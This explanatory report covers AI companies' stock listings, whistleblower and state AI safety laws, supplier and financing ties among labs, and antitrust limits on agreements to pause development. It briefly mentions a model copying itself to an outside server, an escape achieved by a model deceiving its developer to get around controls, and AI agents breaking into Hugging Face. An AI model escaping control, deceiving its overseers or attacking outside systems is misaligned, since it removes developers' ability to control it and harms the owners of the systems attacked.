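A listing gives employees new protection for reporting fraud, but not for reporting danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies and their subsidiaries from punishing staff who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Staff can report to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. An employee fired for reporting can be reinstated with back pay, but must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. Anthropic's American staff gained this protection in November and xAI's in June, while OpenAI's won't have it until the company lists.

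Suppose a researcher learns that managers cut a model's tests from four weeks to two to meet a launch date. If the company told investors that it had completed the tests, she can report a misleading statement and the act should protect her. If it told them nothing about testing, what she has seen is dangerous but may not be fraud.

Other whistleblower protections also cover private companies. Since 2010 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties in cases worth more than $1 million. It also forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts with staff contained such restrictions.

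California's frontier AI law fits the researcher's problem better. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. But the law doesn't cover an engineer on another team who sees the same test results.

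### Speaking during an offering

American law limits what a company can say while it is preparing to sell shares, so that it can't stir up demand before buyers have read the prospectus. Google's founders gave an interview to Playboy that was published in August 2004, just before the company's listing, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. Anthropic announced its draft filing in June under Rule 135, which permits little more than the company's name and the basic facts of the planned offering. The notice is a few sentences long and doesn't give a price or number of shares, or name a bank.

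These rules could also discourage a company from speaking openly about danger, but they don't seem to have stopped Anthropic from doing so. Three days after that notice, it argued publicly for having the option to pause AI development, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that it did so knowing about the filing. Amodei's essay on slowing down followed in September. Semafor reported that, in the same month, one of Jacob Coxon's colleagues publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent.

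Amodei's public warnings are blunter than the prospectus, so lawyers may have had more influence on the prospectus than on his speeches. Anthropic also warns investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". That risk continues after the offering and could make managers more careful about what they write down, including in internal emails about a model's test results.

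The formal restrictions are shorter. Dealers must give buyers a prospectus for 25 days after its date, so Anthropic has reason to be careful about what it says until 13 December. After that, it mainly has to avoid giving selected investors material information before everyone else. It can still show unpublished test results to regulators, or to outside evaluators who have agreed to keep them confidential.

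### Rules aimed at safety itself

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act follows in January 2027. Both apply to large developers whether or not they are listed, and address harm to the public rather than to shareholders.

| | SEC rules for listed companies | California | New York, from 2027 |
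|---|---|---|---|
| What they must report quickly | Certain events, including material cyberattacks | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents |
| Deadline | Four business days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The public | The state's emergency office, or an authority that can act on an imminent danger | The state |
| What a breach can cost | Investors' losses, plus penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

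Even California's law might not require the developer to report the model that copied itself to an outside server. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. An escape that harmed no one could still count if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, so the public would see only an anonymised yearly summary.

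The fines are small compared with revenue. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Shareholder suits can cost hundreds of times more, as Alphabet's did. But the company and its insurers usually pay, not the managers, so current shareholders end up compensating former ones. Such suits would be harder to bring against SpaceX, because its bylaws restrict shareholders to individual claims.

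State AI laws regulate some conduct that securities law does not. California's, for example, requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. SpaceX told investors that such laws could "delay or halt deployment" of new systems, so it evidently expects them to impose some costs. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped the ban when it amended the law. Neither state requires developers to get its approval before releasing a model.

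Illinois also requires an independent audit, which addresses the weakness of letting developers report on themselves. An auditor can check the test records to see whether a company did what it promised. That helps less if the promise is as weak as xAI's limit on dishonesty. Grok 4.1 narrowly met that limit, so an auditor checking only for compliance would have had to pass the model.

Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

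The accord closely resembles what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for company accounts, but without the criminal penalty. Under that act, the chief executive must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. In June, SpaceX described no board committee for AI safety, so the accord could change more at xAI than at Anthropic or OpenAI, which already had such committees.

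A listing could make the accord partly enforceable. If SpaceX or Anthropic falsely told investors that it had carried out the accord's audits, the investors could sue, and an employee who reported the false statement would have federal whistleblower protection. A company could avoid that risk by doing the audits or by not mentioning them in its reports to investors.

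## What happens when AI rivals supply, fund and buy one another?

AI companies that compete for customers also rent computers to each other, own each other's shares and buy tools that their rivals' customers use. SpaceX trains Grok and is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers. Google develops Gemini, supplies Anthropic with chips and owns part of it. Each company still controls its own releases, and these ties don't reduce the number of competitors. But they commit Anthropic to payments that continue during a pause, and they give some rivals the means to hurt it.

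### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion on 10 November, almost all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Many reports give $750–800 billion because the first public version of the prospectus left the total blank and journalists added up the deals themselves.

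| Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners in the confidential draft |
| 26 October | $782–807 billion | Journalists' sum of the deals named in the public prospectus |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's updated total |

The sum for 26 October comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It includes $125–150 billion of Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031 but excludes from its own total. Without these chips, the named deals come to about $657 billion. Most of the remaining $240 billion or so must come from agreements that Anthropic didn't name in October, although later changes and interest may explain some of it.

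Anthropic may not end up spending all of the $895 billion it had committed to data centres as of 2 November. About $213.8 billion of that was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic could not easily avoid spending the remainder, roughly $680 billion.

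| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default | Shareholder and lender |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach that Google doesn't fix | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice | Rival |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach that Amazon doesn't fix | Shareholder, reseller and rival |
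| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver | Shareholder, reseller and part-owner of OpenAI |

Several suppliers also bought non-voting shares alongside the November listing. Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). Because these shares carry no votes, any influence these companies have over Anthropic comes from their contracts.

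### What a pause would cost

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion for computing in the year to September 2027, an average of $5.9 billion a month. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. Its monthly computing bill alone will therefore be slightly larger than its recent monthly revenue.

| Anthropic | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Computing expenses, July–September 2026 | $3.3 billion |
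| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $5.7 billion |
| Commitments due, October 2026–September 2027 | $5.9 billion |
| Commitments due, October 2027–December 2030 | $9.7 billion |

The last figure is the $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030, minus the first year's share, divided by 39 months. Some of these payments may never come due, and Anthropic will also sign new contracts. SpaceX alone will charge about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, more than half of Anthropic's recent monthly revenue.

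The cost of a pause depends on which work Anthropic stops. In the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of its computing went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped all of that work for a month, it would pay about $3.9 billion for idle capacity at next year's average rate. But it could use much of the capacity to serve customers instead, because demand for Claude has exceeded its supply of computing. In the third quarter, when demand exceeded the capacity it had under contract, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices. A month without training could cost far less than $3.9 billion at first, and the larger loss would come later, if rivals used the month to get ahead.

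Withdrawing every Claude model would be much more expensive. Anthropic would lose about $5.7 billion of revenue a month and still owe its suppliers. Even then, after meeting the first year's commitments, it would have almost $180 billion left from its cash and the proceeds of the listing for salaries and other costs.

A short pause is therefore affordable, but a slowdown of several years is much harder to finance. Revenue would have to rise by about 70 per cent just to cover the average computing bill from late 2027 to 2030.

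### What a supplier could do to a rival

SpaceX has the clearest means of putting pressure on Anthropic because it can cancel their computing contracts. Either company can give 90 days' notice once the no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end as early as late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk said in May that the short lease on Colossus was SpaceX's idea and that the company "might need it back", as The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports. He also promised not to leave Anthropic stranded.

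Suppose SpaceX gave notice that it was ending its computing contract while Anthropic was testing a new model. Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity worth $3.1 billion a month. It could buy short-term computing at a higher price, serve fewer customers or do less research. Managers might find it easier to shorten a safety test than to turn away paying customers. Even a threat to end the contract might be enough to make Anthropic hurry, without SpaceX mentioning the test.

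But SpaceX would lose a lot of money by leaving. A customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google also rents computing from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month. Musk swore in July that he wouldn't sabotage Anthropic. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two customers now provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk has warned that renting out computers may pay better than developing new AI.

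If SpaceX earns more from Claude's growth than from Grok's, it has less reason to rush out a new Grok. It would also lose income if an accident shut Anthropic down. But the rent it collects gives it a reason to oppose any slowdown that reduces the demand for computing.

The other large suppliers are less able to withdraw, but they can influence Anthropic through their role in selling Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Explained*. The three companies could promote their own models instead, or refuse to sell a Claude model they thought unsafe. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic told investors these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

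Some of Anthropic's financing rewards speed more directly. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) towards Anthropic's lease payments. The interest rate is 9 per cent, rising to 13 per cent if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the increase would cost $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85 per cent of the market price, which would dilute other shareholders. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

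None of these terms mentions safety. A long delay, whatever the reason, could still trigger the higher interest rate if it kept revenue below the agreed level. No supplier is publicly known to have used its position to change a release decision at Anthropic, but if one had, outsiders would probably see only that a model launched earlier or later than expected.

### SpaceX and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between different companies' AI models. Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, in August for $60 billion in shares. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and had already trained a model with Anysphere.

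On 28 August, after SpaceX acquired Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop providing models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, given its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts (OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026)). Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

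Programmers could still have connected Cursor to OpenAI with their own accounts, but Cursor would have lost its contractual access to new models such as Astra, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC. IDC thinks the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Anthropic had set a precedent in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy Windsurf, a tool similar to Cursor.

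OpenAI then reversed its plan to cut off access. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, with "stronger protections" on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Neither company has explained the protections in detail. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

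The new terms may have settled OpenAI's concerns. But outsiders can't tell how much of the original objection was about safety and how much was about helping a competitor, since the same contract terms address both. A tool is also no longer neutral once a model developer owns it. SpaceX says Grok Build will keep supporting other companies' models, but SpaceX decides which model appears first and may learn from users' choices how to improve Grok.

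These disputes matter for outside safety research because evaluators also need access to models. When Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms, it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety evaluations and benchmarking. If every contract included this exception, companies could prevent rivals from copying their models and still let them test the models for faults.

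### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Nvidia confirmed in September that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Nvidia gains when more people run AI on its chips, so it has a commercial reason to keep the site open and free. Nvidia can also pay for better security, which Hugging Face needed after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July.

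However, Nvidia competes with AMD and Google in chips, and many developers use Hugging Face's software to run models on all three companies' hardware. Even if everything stayed open, Nvidia could make the software work first and best on its own chips. It also publishes its own AI models and could display them more prominently than others on Hugging Face.

Outside safety researchers depend on Hugging Face more than on Cursor. Laboratories usually let outsiders send questions to their best models but not examine how those models work inside. Researchers therefore study models whose weights anyone can download from Hugging Face, and they share their test data there too. If Nvidia changed the site's rules, they could move the files elsewhere, since most licences allow copying, but they would lose time and many of their users.

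Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may also affect what the public hears about accidents. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to their suppliers. If either laboratory's agents attacked Hugging Face, the managers deciding how much to publish would work for an investor in the attacker. Nvidia could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an independent security team publish its findings without the parent company's approval.

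### Would fewer racers be safer?

The argument for mergers between frontier AI companies relies on the race model, in which fewer teams usually take fewer risks. If Anthropic and OpenAI were one company, it wouldn't need to launch two flagship models eight days apart, and it could use its lead over everyone else to test its models for longer. Governments would also have fewer laboratories to inspect.

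OpenAI once promised to do something similar without a merger. Its charter of April 2018 warned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become a race that left no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter left the details to individual agreements but suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

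OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets this condition, and the promise has no visible influence on what it does now. In November it was still matching Anthropic's prices, and in a December memo Brockman told staff to judge projects by revenue. OpenAI could argue that this is consistent with the charter because it may not consider Anthropic close enough to the goal or careful enough. But OpenAI makes both judgements itself, so it would be very hard for outsiders to show that it had broken the promise. The charter is also separate from the legal document that sets the duties of OpenAI's directors.

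OpenAI would find the clause hard to follow even in good faith. The lead has passed between companies every few months, so OpenAI might stop competing with the leader just before that company fell behind. OpenAI's staff and investors, who have staked a lot of money on its success, would also have to accept the decision. The promise would be more credible if an outside body decided when the condition was met and OpenAI had agreed in advance how much computing power it would hand over.

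### Power in fewer hands

The same charter committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and concentration of power is the main objection to having fewer competitors. A single leading company could choose who gets the most capable model and at what price. Governments that relied on the company for defence would struggle to punish it. If Musk bought another laboratory with SpaceX's shares, he could make its release decisions too.

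Rivals also check each other. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published some of the faults they found. Employees who object to a company's conduct can leave for a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. A merger leaves them one fewer competitor to join, although it may also prompt unhappy researchers to found a new laboratory, which would restore the original number of competitors. The race model leaves this out because it assumes a fixed number of teams.

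Concentration can also allow a single flaw to affect many users at once, for example if most companies ran their software with the same model. The supply deals carry a similar risk without removing any competitor. SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting part of the Colossus sites to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2026). A fire or cyberattack there could disrupt both companies.

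The financing links these companies, so one company's failure could cause losses at others. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are lending to a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic stops paying. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia finance professor cited by UA.News, says such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. A government that wanted to impose a long pause would have to consider the effect on lenders as well as on AI companies.

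Having fewer competing companies would be safer if the one that remained were careful and outsiders could make it stay careful. A small group of people controls releases at each of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a merger would also increase the harm done by choosing the wrong group.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have examined many of these ties but have not broken up any of the main partnerships. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it couldn't investigate Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as mergers. Anthropic's British sales were too small in Amazon's case, and Google hadn't gained enough influence over Anthropic. The CMA decided similarly on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, finding that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not taken control. Anthropic has grown so much since the 2024 decisions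 that it might well meet the sales test today.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of the same three partnerships. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it costly to change cloud provider, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about their partners. Access to this information matters for safety because a supplier that learns when a rival will finish training can time its own launch around that date. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

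In November 2024, as part of its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would harm it, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios described the inquiry as being about AI safety, so the investigation isn't evidence that the FTC suspects them of restricting competition.

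A full merger of the two leaders would face much stronger opposition. Observer cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic receives 55 per cent of what American businesses spend on language models through direct software connections, and OpenAI 31 per cent. Regulators measure concentration with an index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Merging the two would raise the index by 2 × 55 × 31, or 3,410 points. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is illegal if it creates a company with more than 30 per cent of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points.

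### Would the law allow an agreement to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised each other not to release a stronger model for six months, prosecutors could treat them as a cartel. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, and managers up to ten years in prison.

A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. An AI company arguing that competition was unsafe would face the same objection, although a court might be more lenient towards a narrow agreement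 to run a particular test before release.

Many other kinds of cooperation carry much less risk. Laboratories can warn each other about dangerous flaws, pay for joint safety research or help write common test standards, as long as they don't discuss prices or launch dates. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. Each can also pause alone, as OpenAI did in 2026. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but the answer might take months. During the pandemic in 2020, the American agencies promised to answer urgent public health requests within seven days, and they could make the same promise for AI.

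European law is somewhat more flexible because it can exempt an agreement that benefits consumers enough, provided the restrictions are necessary and some competition remains. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined several proposals for cooperation between AI companies under European law, including OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. They found possible conflicts with competition law but thought careful design could reduce them.

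Antitrust law therefore makes Amodei's proposal for coordination within the industry riskier than his proposal for outside evaluators. It would also complicate OpenAI's charter promise. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but an agreement to leave the market and give a rival its computing power could look like an illegal deal between competitors, or a merger that regulators would want to review. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.
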